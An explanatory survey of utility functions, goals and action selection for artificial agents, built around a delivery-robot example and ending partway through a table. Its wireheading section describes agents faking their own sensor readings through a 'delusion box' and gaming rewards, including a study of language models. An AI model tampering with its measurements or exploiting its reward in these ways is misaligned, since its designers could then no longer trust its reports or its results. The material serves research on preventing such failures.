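EU(agent, environment) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *u*(*r*) P(*r* | agent, environment)

In one example from the slides, the first agent gets 8 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.6, an average of 9.8. The second gets 70, 9 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, an average of 15.8. The second agent is optimal, although it would do worse than the first agent 54% of the time if their results were independent.

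### What a goal leaves out

A yes-or-no goal test is a utility function with only two values, so an agent that maximises its expected utility also maximises its probability of success. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) report the converse from their earlier work, that two-valued functions are the only ones for which the plan more likely to achieve the goal always has the higher expected utility.

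Such a function treats a delivery one minute late as no better than no delivery, and it ranks all successful plans equally, regardless of the resources they use. This was nevertheless the standard approach in planning research. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms in the proceedings of three conferences held between 1992 and 1996. Of these, 55 defined success only by whether the final state satisfied the goal.

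In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) considered a further problem, which arises when an agent has several goals and having a goal means that every state satisfying it is at least as good as every state that doesn't. Suppose the robot can either deliver the parcel or recharge, but not both. Its delivery goal makes delivering at least as good as recharging, and its recharging goal implies the reverse, so the two must be equally good. With any number of independent goals, the robot can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure.

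Doyle and colleagues proposed a weaker definition, under which a state that satisfies the goal is better than an otherwise identical state that doesn't. Delivering is then better than not delivering at the same level of charge. Under this definition, either delivery or recharging can matter more, and the designer must specify which.

Replacing goals with an unrestricted utility function also makes planning harder. A planner can work backwards from a goal such as "parcel in the office" to the conditions it requires, such as an open door and a parcel in the tray. With only a function that returns a number for each complete run, the planner has to construct whole plans and compare them, with no indication of how to improve a bad one.

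### Partial satisfaction, deadlines and costs

Haddawy and Hanks looked for a middle way, a utility function in which the goals remain visible. In its simplest form, the utility of a run *c* is a weighted sum:

*U*(*c*) = *k*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*c*) + … + *k*<sub>*n*</sub>*U*<sub>*n*</sub>(*c*) + *k*<sub>R</sub>*U*<sub>R</sub>(*c*)

Each *U*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how fully the run satisfies goal *i*, and *U*<sub>R</sub> measures how well it conserves resources such as fuel and time. The weights *k* show how much of one utility the agent would give up for another. For a goal with a deadline, *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is itself a weighted sum over time, Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the agent achieves at time *t* and *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is smaller the later the agent is.

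In their worked example, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse by a deadline, and deliveries lose all value after 40 minutes. The weight for minute *t* is (41 − *t*)/820, so it falls steadily from 40/820 to 1/820. Delivering *x* tons in a given minute has a value of 10*x* before weighting. Two plans each deliver only two tons:

| Plan | Possible outcome | Probability | Utility |
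|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ton in each of minutes 1 and 2 | 0.5 | (40 × 10 + 39 × 10) / 820 = 0.963 |
| 1 | Two tons in minute 1 | 0.5 | (40 × 20) / 820 = 0.976 |
| 2 | Two tons in minute 2 | 0.6 | (39 × 20) / 820 = 0.951 |
| 2 | Two tons in minute 1 | 0.4 | (40 × 20) / 820 = 0.976 |

Plan 1 is slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.970 compared with 0.961 for plan 2. If success required delivering all four tons, both plans would have failed. The scores are close to 1 because Haddawy and Hanks assigned a utility of 1 to delivering a tenth of a ton every minute for 40 minutes. Delivering all four tons in the first minute would score about 1.95.

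Accounting for resource use can reverse the result. With invented weights of 0.9 for the delivery goal and 0.1 for fuel, plan 2 becomes the better choice once its fuel score is about 0.08 higher than plan 1's.

A sum like this is valid only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. In the tomato example, anything beyond four tons is worthless, so the value of a ton depends on how much has already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks handle this by counting only the first four tons. Like the Tileworld counters, this puts some of the history into the quantity the agent evaluates.

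They also discuss a truck that must be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where neither is useful without the other. The designer has to treat these as two parts of one goal. But two goals can be hard to achieve together and still have independent values. If the only road to the depot is muddy, the truck may be unable to arrive clean, but this affects only the probabilities, not how much a clean truck or a truck at the depot is worth.

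On the robot's first trip, Fulbright's *U* contained the values 10 for delivery and 2 for recharging. These values are attached to goals, so they are closer to Haddawy and Hanks's weights than to a utility function over states or runs.

### From preferences to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences are enough to determine a utility function. The preferences have to cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four conditions:

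- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Independence: the agent's preference between *A* and *B* stays the same if it mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery *C*.
- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

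Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. For example, the robot's values of 10 for delivering on time, 6 for delivering late and 0 for getting stranded could equally be 120, 80 and 20. In both cases, delivering late for sure is exactly as good as a 60% chance of delivering on time and a 40% chance of getting stranded. Haddawy and Hanks find their weights by asking a decision maker for probabilities of this kind.

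Completeness is a strong condition if an agent's goals are very different from each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a reward assumes the agent can compare all outcomes and measure them on a common scale.

Independence fails for some goals with a limit on risk. Suppose the robot must deliver as quickly as it can while keeping its chance of getting stranded to 5% or less. A fast plan is worth 9 but has a 10% chance of stranding the robot, so it has to choose a slow, safe plan worth 6. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at the dock. The fast plan's risk falls to 5%, which is within the limit, so the robot prefers the fast plan. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a similar example and show that these goals can also violate continuity.

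Continuity also fails if some outcome is infinitely bad. With the values above, the robot would accept up to a 40% risk of getting stranded to deliver on time. But if the maintenance goal is absolute, no chance of success can compensate for any extra risk. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single number can't represent such preferences. The agent needs two, one for safety and one for everything else, and it considers the second only when options are equally safe. They also show that the best policies under this scheme keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards. But the scheme is so strict that the robot will never leave the dock if every trip carries some risk and waiting there carries none.

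### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Rewards in reinforcement learning are usually Markov, which means that they depend only on the latest step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested the hypothesis by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. They found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

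An even smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The difficulty is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let *V*<sub>12</sub> be the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns in the two states, so

*V*<sub>12</sub> + *V*<sub>21</sub> = *V*<sub>11</sub> + *V*<sub>22</sub>

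The two acceptable policies, shown on the left, can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. The delivery robot would have the same problem if its task were to choose either side of the corridor and stay on it. A reward for keeping left at position 5 can't depend on whether the robot kept left at position 4.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of these sets. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

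*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes an easy solution for the case where only one policy is acceptable. The designer gives the agent a reward of +1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. This makes the hypothesis true for that case, but only if the designer already knows what the agent should do in every state.

Bowling and colleagues started from preferences over histories instead of sets of policies. If those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility for each history, and the reward for a step can simply be the amount by which it changes that utility. Such a reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, a fifth condition is necessary and sufficient. They call it temporal γ-indifference, and in terms of utilities it is

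*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

Here *t*·*A* is the step *t* followed by the history *A*, and γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it. In the two-state task, the agent should take action 2 in the second state if it took action 1 in the first, and action 1 in the second if it took action 2 in the first. Its preference in the second state reverses depending on its first action, so the task violates the fifth condition.

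The Tileworld ratio also violates this condition. Filling one hole out of two is as good as filling five out of ten, but if another filled hole comes first, the ratios become 2/3 and 6/11. The original difference was zero, so multiplying it by γ cannot give the new, nonzero difference. The ratio meets the other four conditions because it is a utility over runs and the agent maximises its expected value. It is therefore a coherent goal, but it needs a reward that depends on the history of the run.

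A reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states, takes in events and outputs rewards, can provide that memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it keeps just enough of the history to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms still work. For the corridor task, the machine has to store only which side the robot chose and whether it has ever changed sides.

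In Tileworld, the reward machine has to count the holes that have appeared and the holes that have been filled. With at most 100 holes, there are 5,151 possible combinations of these two counts, but a finite machine isn't enough if the number of holes is unlimited. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) identifies counting as a weakness of reward machines and extends them with a more expressive language that can count.

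Another approach is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of acceptable deterministic policies, including sets that a single reward can't express, can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards.

Researchers still disagree about how much these results matter. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis doesn't cover. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing reward functions with explicit goals and constraints, arguing that maximising reward makes an agent's plans impossible to interpret.

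Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences. They treat rewards as notation whose meaning is the preferences over policies that the rewards produce, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal, and a small change to a reward function can change the goal it expresses.

For example, a designer might add a reward of 1 for each move towards the office to help the robot learn. The robot could then collect more reward by shuttling between positions 4 and 5 than by delivering anything. If each move away from the office gives a reward of -1, the shuttling adds nothing overall. Abel and Ho cite a result by Andrew Ng and others that such extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they are, as here, a difference between the values of the new and old positions.

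### Observed success and actual success

Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for goals that concern the agent's own observations and actions. An agent with such a goal has no reason to prefer a true observation to a false one that looks the same. (They also prove a version in which the goal concerns what the designer observes.)

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can change their own inputs. It imagines a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors that replaces each observation with whatever the agent chooses. Suppose the delivery robot's utility is 1 whenever the gauge reads 15–20. If the robot can overwrite the gauge's signal, it can get full utility anywhere in the corridor while its battery runs down.

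*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out Ring and Orseau's argument for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists. If the agent uses the box, it expects at least *P*, because the box always gives a reward of 1 if it exists. If the agent doesn't use the box, it expects at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is the average reward it can earn without the box when the box exists. With *r* = 0.8, using the box is better once *P* exceeds about 0.83. The agent can become that confident by exploring. Ring and Orseau make a similar argument for agents that seek a goal defined on observations.

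This problem is a form of wireheading, which takes its name from rats that neglected to eat to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but is a poor guide to what the designer wanted. A better reward function can fix a poor measurement, but it can't stop an agent from interfering with the measurement.

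Limiting the reward an agent can get from satisfying a need doesn't necessarily keep it on task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on agents with an internal need signal, where the total reward from satisfying the need had a proven upper limit. The agents learned through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In both tasks, they relieved the need without solving the task, even though solving it was optimal in every setting the researchers checked. Agents did worse with a signal they could fill by themselves than with no signal. A modest penalty for resetting the signal restored their performance.

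Hibbard's solution is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h*, which includes its actions as well as its observations. It then works out how probable each sequence *z* of the model's internal states is, and averages their utilities:

*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*)

Under this definition, the robot's utility depends on how much charge the battery probably has, and a fake reading doesn't change that estimate. The robot's model includes the fact that it overwrote the signal, so a reading of 15–20 is equally likely at every level of charge, and Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged.

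Faking the reading can also do harm, because the robot loses information it needs. If it faked the result of the test that measures its exact charge, it would have to choose between delivering and charging without knowing whether it had 10 units or 14.

Hibbard proves that an agent in a simple example will not alter its observations. The environment has three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent could replace its observations with any values it liked, but it would then lose track of the pattern and guess the third variable less accurately.

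This argument depends on the random disturbances, because in a fully predictable environment an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by ignoring its sensors. Hibbard supports his approach with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The approach also requires the designer to describe something in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. In Hibbard's example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". If the learned model contains no such variable, or several, the utility function has nothing definite to refer to. Hibbard thinks designers will usually know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, for instance a person's name, address and photographs. But the model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who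 mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

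## Choosing and carrying out actions

### Uncertain outcomes

Fulbright's *do* function returns exactly one next state, which suits "move left" in an empty corridor but not "wait" outside the shut office door. Whether the door opens depends on the people inside, and the robot's state contains no facts about them.

The slides *Intelligent Agents* treat the physical world as non-deterministic for all practical purposes. Their counterpart to *do* takes the whole run so far and returns a set of possible next states. For "wait", the set contains one state with the door open and one with it shut, but it doesn't show how likely each is. The robot can get those likelihoods from the transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which it has already used to update its belief state.

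When *do* gives each action one certain result, the agent can choose using only a ranking of states, and it can fix a whole sequence of actions in advance. When probabilities replace *do*, the agent also needs to know how much better one state is than another. It also needs a policy, which gives an action for each state it might end up in, instead of a fixed sequence.

### The expected-utility rule

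Fulbright lists the inputs of the *action* function but not how it turns them into a choice. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *U*(*s*′)

In the tuple, *K* would supply the probabilities, *M* the current state, and *G* and *U* together the utility of each outcome.

Suppose the robot is outside the shut door with the parcel and plenty of charge, one time step before the office closes. The door has a 20% chance of opening in any time step. Delivery is worth 10. If the robot leaves now, the mail room can still send the parcel another way today, which is worth 4. If the office closes while the robot is waiting, the parcel is stuck until morning, which is worth 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

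EU(wait) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

EU(move left) = 4

The robot should leave. If delivery were worth 20, waiting would score 5.6 and the robot should stay, although the three outcomes would still rank in the same order.

### Sequences of actions

Most actions don't lead directly to anything valuable. Moving from position 4 to position 5 delivers nothing, and is useful only because of what the robot can do next. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, therefore defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it:

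*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

Here *r* and γ have the same meaning as in Q-learning, and the expression in square brackets is the quantity that a Q-function estimates.

One can solve the equation by working backwards from closing time. One time step before closing, the robot's best action is to leave, so being outside the shut door is worth 4. Two time steps before closing, waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 (with γ = 1 and no reward for waiting itself), and leaving is worth 4. The robot should therefore wait once, then leave if the door is still shut. Deciding in advance to wait until closing time would be worth only 4.88. If *do* returned only the most likely outcome, the robot would predict that the door would stay shut and leave immediately.

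### The cost of an exact answer

The delivery robot has 1,386 states and six actions, so one pass through the Bellman equation evaluates 8,316 state-action combinations, which is easy for a computer. But every new fact multiplies the number of states, so ten more doors, each open or shut, would raise it to about 1.4 million.

Fulbright's *action* function depends on the percept and the contents of four stores. If *M*, *G*, *K*, *U* and *T* had only ten possible values each, a full table for *action* would have 100,000 entries, and *model*, *learn*, *alter* and *assess* would each need a table of the same size. Ten is a very low figure, since the robot has 96 percepts, and giving each of its two goals a whole-number value from 0 to 12 allows 169 versions of *U*. With ten values for each of the other three, the table would have about 16 million entries.

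Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, considered solving such a problem exactly for a simulated animal. He estimated that the problem had about 10<sup>100</sup> states, even after coarse rounding, and he couldn't calculate the transition probabilities accurately. He decided that exact solutions were infeasible and instead compared mechanisms that required less computation.

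### Conflicts between goals

Mechanisms that need less computation usually evaluate each action separately for each goal and then resolve any conflicts. They can do this with a weighted sum, like Haddawy and Hanks's, or with strict priority, like the safety-first scheme of Shakerinava and colleagues.

These methods can choose differently. Suppose the robot has two options, with invented scores for safety (the chance of getting back to the dock) and for delivery:

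| Option | Safety | Delivery | Weighted sum, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to the office | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| Go back and charge first | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.795 |

The weighted sum favours going on. Strict priority for safety favours going back, which gains 0.02 on safety but loses 0.4 on delivery. The weighted sum would favour going back only if safety had more than 95% of the weight.

Strict priority spares the designer from choosing weights for delivery and safety, but it makes even a tiny difference in safety outweigh any difference in delivery. A common compromise is to give the important goal a trigger, so that recharging comes first only when the charge is below some level. Choosing that level involves much the same trade-off as choosing the weights.

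Most behaviour-based robots, which run many simple routines at once, each linking sensors to actions, nevertheless have a fixed order of priority built in, according to Yang's (2023) survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*. Their most basic routines include avoiding obstacles and charging the battery. Other behaviour-based robots select a routine by voting or by spreading activation.

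### Maes's networks

Pattie Maes designed the best-known mechanism based on spreading activation, which Rhodes (1995) describes in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*. Each behaviour is a module with three lists: preconditions that must be true before it can run, an "add list" of facts it should make true, and a "delete list" of facts it should make false. For the delivery robot, the module "put parcel in office" would have the preconditions "at the office", "door open" and "parcel in tray". Its add list would contain "parcel in office", and its delete list "parcel in tray".

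Each module has a numerical activation level. Goals raise the activation of modules that would achieve them and lower that of modules that would undo them. Conditions that are currently true raise the activation of modules that have them as preconditions. Modules also pass activation to each other. If the robot isn't at the office, "put parcel in office" can't run, so it passes activation back to "go to office", which would supply the missing precondition. A module runs once its preconditions are true and its activation exceeds a threshold. The network can therefore produce a sensible sequence of actions without comparing whole plans.

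Maes found these networks fast and robust in unpredictable environments. When Rhodes extended them to longer tasks, the system often repeated a failed action forever. When he adjusted the settings to prevent this, it often switched back and forth between two ways of reaching a goal and completed neither. He thought both problems occurred because the network kept no record of which modules had failed. The original networks can also become very large, because they have no variables. A robot with 50 tools might need 50 modules for picking up a tool and another 50 for getting within reach of one.

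### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell tested Maes's mechanism and four others on a simulated animal in a 25 × 25 grid. The animal had 35 actions and faced 13 problems, including finding food and water, avoiding predators, keeping clean and returning to its den at night. It could live for at most 5,000 time steps, and its score was the number of times it mated before it died.

He ran each mechanism about 1,650 times, with a new random layout each time, in each of four versions of the world. One was the standard version, and the others changed how well the animal perceived things, found its way or carried out its actions.

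| Mechanism | How it chooses | Standard world | Altered perception | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | All needs pass preferences down to the actions, and the action with the highest combined score wins | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need takes control and picks an action | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One need wins, then one way of meeting it, then one action | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.11 |
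| Lorenz | The urge to meet a need builds up like water in a tank | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.71 |
| Maes | Activation spreads between modules | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The winner was Tyrrell's own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton. He thought its main advantage was finding compromises. An animal near a cliff can walk towards food in a direction that also takes it away from the edge, whereas a mechanism that serves one need at a time makes it go directly away from the cliff. Tyrrell gave the hierarchical decision structure the same lower-level connections but didn't let it combine preferences, and it scored about a quarter less on average. With altered perception, though, the gap was only 0.13, about the size of its standard error, so combining preferences may have made no difference there.

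How a mechanism combines preferences also matters. The first version of the winning design added them up, and its animals never mated. Food in sight, remembered food and exploration could each add a preference for moving west, so the sum could count a single need three times. Tyrrell changed the rule to give extra weight to the strongest preferences for and against each action. He also added penalties for distant or uncertain rewards, so that the animal would eat food in front of it instead of setting off towards other food.

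Maes's network had a similar problem, which Tyrrell couldn't fix in four attempts. In her design, hunger activates three eating modules, which pass activation back to "approach food". Because all three inputs come from one need, the network should average them. "Explore" receives activation for food, water and mating, so the network should add those inputs. The network can't distinguish these cases, and no single rule suits both. Also, a module that couldn't run yet and the module preparing the way for it could keep raising each other's activation. As a result, the animal often walked towards water when it could have eaten food on the spot.

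Tyrrell warned that his scores were only weak evidence about which mechanism is better in general. Optimising the settings automatically proved infeasible, so he tuned each mechanism by hand for about the same amount of time. He gave more weight to faults he could trace to a mechanism's basic design, as with Maes's network.

A later result supports his caution. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested her own system, Edmund, in Tyrrell's world, and it outperformed his winning mechanism. After each action, Edmund rechecks its list of drives and attends to the highest-priority one whose trigger applies. It gives up the compromises that Tyrrell valued, but Bryson argues that its simpler structure makes good behaviour easier to design. Tyrrell and Bryson each designed the mechanism that won their own test, and Tyrrell's scored zero before he refined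 it, so differences in tuning may explain much of the gap between the better mechanisms.

### Bounded optimality

None of these mechanisms finds the best action every time, so a designer needs some other standard for judging them. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed one that takes the agent's hardware into account. They start from three older standards:

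- Perfect rationality requires the agent to maximise expected utility at every instant. Computation takes time, so no real agent can do this in a non-trivial environment.
- Calculative rationality requires the agent to arrive eventually at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.
- Metalevel rationality requires the agent to choose the best combination of computation and action. But working out what to compute also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem.

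Russell and Subramanian look for the best program instead of the best action. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l*</sub> *V*(*l*, machine, **E**)

Here *l* ranges over all programs the machine can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. *V* is the program's average utility across these environments, including the effects of any delay while it computes.

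For example, suppose a machine has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unfinished answer is worth nothing. The 7-second procedure gives the best answers but finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program built from these procedures does better.

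Russell and Subramanian applied the same reasoning to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, with slower ones reading more accurately. At the machine's ideal speed of six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks, run one after another until the next letter came, performed about 7% better than the best single network with no extra computing power.

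Bounded optimality is an achievable standard because it is limited to programs that the machine can run. It also explains why a good agent might not calculate expected utilities. On a small enough chip, the best program for the delivery robot might be a few rules about when to turn back.

The designer still has to find the best program, which is usually hard. Russell and Subramanian proved their results for very simple agents, which run fixed procedures in order and whose decisions don't affect later ones. For more complex agents, they suggested a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if it can match any other program on the original machine when it runs on a machine faster by some fixed factor. They left open how bounded optimality applies to an agent that learns, which may have to keep rewriting its own program.

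The designer must also supply the machine, the environments and their probabilities, and the utility function. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. In Fulbright's model, *assess* can change the values in *U*, but a bounded-optimality test would still score the robot by the designer's function. By that test, including *assess* in the program is worthwhile only if it raises the robot's score.

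## How rising urgency reorders goals

On the delivery robot's first trip, *assess* raised the value of recharging from 2 to 12, above the value of delivery. Fulbright gives no rule for calculating the 12 and says only that the value rises as the charge falls. *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals* (Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003) proposed a rule of the right general form, in which a goal's worth depends on the intensity of the motivation behind it. The agent then needs a way to calculate that intensity. Some designs use the time left to act and others use how much of a resource is missing, and the two methods can give different results.

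### Importance, urgency and insistence

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, distinguish several properties of a goal that a single value would combine. One is importance, which is how much the goal matters to the agent, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A means to a very important end can be unimportant if the agent can reach that end in other ways. For example, if the corridor had a second dock at position 10, getting back to the dock at 0 would matter less.

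Urgency can be terminal or gradual. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is the loss that comes with delay, as when a student loses 5 points for each day a paper is late. A goal can have both. The tomatoes in Haddawy and Hanks's example lose a little value every minute, and after 40 minutes they lose whatever value is left.

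Beaudoin and Sloman point out that urgency need not rise steadily. Their example is planting seeds, which depends on the season. The robot's battery is another example. At position 4 with 9 units of charge, the robot needs 4 units to reach the dock, so it has 5 to spare. If it keeps moving right, it can make two more moves and still get back. If it turns round, its charge falls from 9 to 5 on the way to the dock, but it has 5 units to spare at every step because each move uses one unit and shortens the trip by one. The terminal urgency of recharging therefore stays the same while the battery empties, which can't be detected from the charge alone.

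Working out importance and urgency takes time, and an agent with many goals can't do it for all of them. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore add insistence, a quick and rough estimate of both that determines whether a goal gets any attention. A filter blocks goals whose insistence is below some threshold, and the threshold can rise when the agent is doing something important. The filter can mistakenly block an urgent goal whose insistence is too low. To study this, they designed a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, injure each other or run out of charge. The nursemaid receives more reports of trouble than it can respond to.

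Beaudoin and Sloman also object to the common assumption that all motives fit on one numerical scale. An agent can act on information that isn't a quantity. For example, a committee member who won't tolerate unjustified discrimination can oppose a proposal for that reason alone, without calculating how bad it is. Some goals also serve ends that have no common unit, such as health and friendship. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that people's preferences aren't transitive, as they would be if people measured all their goals on one scale.

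This argument is mainly about people, so it doesn't show that a robot would do worse with a single scale. The robot has to go either left or right, and if its preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single scale can represent them. The argument does show that choosing the scale is a design decision. Someone has to decide how much delay is worth how much risk of getting stranded, because facts about the battery don't determine that trade-off.

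### Alarms

Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, made something like insistence into a function of time. Each goal has an alarm, whose intensity shows how appropriate it is to act on the goal now. For a goal with a deadline, the agent estimates how long the goal will take and subtracts this from the deadline. The result, *t*<sub>max</sub>, is the latest time at which it can safely start. There is also a time *t*<sub>0</sub> before which acting would be pointless, such as preparing an order of frozen food hours before the customer comes. Between the two, the intensity rises in a straight line:

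*i*(*t*) = *i*<sub>0</sub> + (*i*<sub>max</sub> − *i*<sub>0</sub>) × (*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*t*<sub>max</sub> − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

The maximum, *i*<sub>max</sub>, represents the goal's importance. Norman and Long imagine a hungry hero at lunchtime who sees a train approaching a woman tied to the tracks. The alarms for eating and for rescuing her are both near their maximums, but the rescue's maximum is much higher.

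The agent considers a goal only when the intensity of the goal's alarm reaches a threshold. All alarms share this threshold, which rises as the agent gets busier. Suppose the delivery robot is in the mail room, the office closes at time step 30, and the trip takes six moves, so *t*<sub>max</sub> is 24. Let the intensity rise linearly from 0 at step 4 to 1 at step 24. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot considers the delivery at step 14. With a threshold of 0.8, it waits until step 20. If it has committed to five steps of other work, it uses the intensity the alarm will have five steps later, and these times become 9 and 15.

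The method depends on an estimate of how long the goal will take. If the robot unexpectedly has to wait five steps for the office door, the delivery takes 11 steps. A robot that left at step 14 arrives at step 25, but one that left at step 20 arrives at step 31, one step too late. Errors in the estimate are therefore more likely to make a busy agent late. Norman and Long acknowledge this source of error and suggest generous rules of thumb, such as allowing an hour for any journey across London.

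They tested the mechanism on a simulated agent that runs a warehouse. In their extended example, one alarm is for filling a customer's order and the other is for restocking. At time 20, the customer arrives early. The agent treats this as a danger to the goal, which immediately pushes the order's alarm over the threshold. The agent starts on the order, and its threshold rises because it is now busy. The restocking alarm reaches its maximum at about time 35, but the agent ignores it. It fills the order at time 38, the threshold falls, and at time 50 it considers restocking. This is sensible if restocking can wait, but the same rule would also delay recharging unless the designer gave recharging a high enough maximum.

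When the agent starts work on a goal, the goal's alarm drops and then grows back, so that the agent checks on the goal later. The alarm for a recurring goal also grows back after the agent achieves the goal. A fixed timetable would suit a weekly restocking but not the delivery robot's battery, which runs down with movement rather than time, so another process would have to monitor the charge and raise the alarm. With these alarms, the agent doesn't have to think about most of its goals most of the time. Norman's thesis, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (1997), describes the alternative as cognitive overload, where an agent spends most of its effort on bookkeeping and search.

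### The MADbot rover

MADbot, short for "Motivated And Goal Directed Robot", watches resource levels directly. Coddington, in *Motivations for MADbot*, describes how it controls a simple Mars rover. A motivation in MADbot is a triple (name, value, importance). The value shows the motivation's current strength, and the importance is meant to settle conflicts between motivations. Each motivation monitors one or more variables that describe the rover, and the rover creates a goal when a value crosses a threshold:

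- Conserve-energy monitors the battery, which starts at 100 units. Below 40, the rover creates a goal to recharge.
- Acquire-data monitors the time since the rover last took a panoramic picture. Above 100, it creates a goal to take another.
- Relocalise monitors the distance travelled since the rover last fixed its position. Above 60, it creates a goal to do so again.
- Communicate-data monitors free storage, which starts at 30 units. Below 10, it creates a goal to send pictures to the lander.

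Two further motivations respond to failed actions and to spare time for replanning.

In the first of two designs, the motivations are separate from the planner, the program that works out a sequence of actions. The planner has no information about charge, storage or distance. The rover starts at waypoint 1 with two goals from its human operators, to photograph objectives 2 and 3. It can recharge at waypoints 1 and 5 and determine its position at waypoint 3.

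| Action | Charge afterwards | Time since last panorama | Distance since last position fix |
|---|---|---|---|
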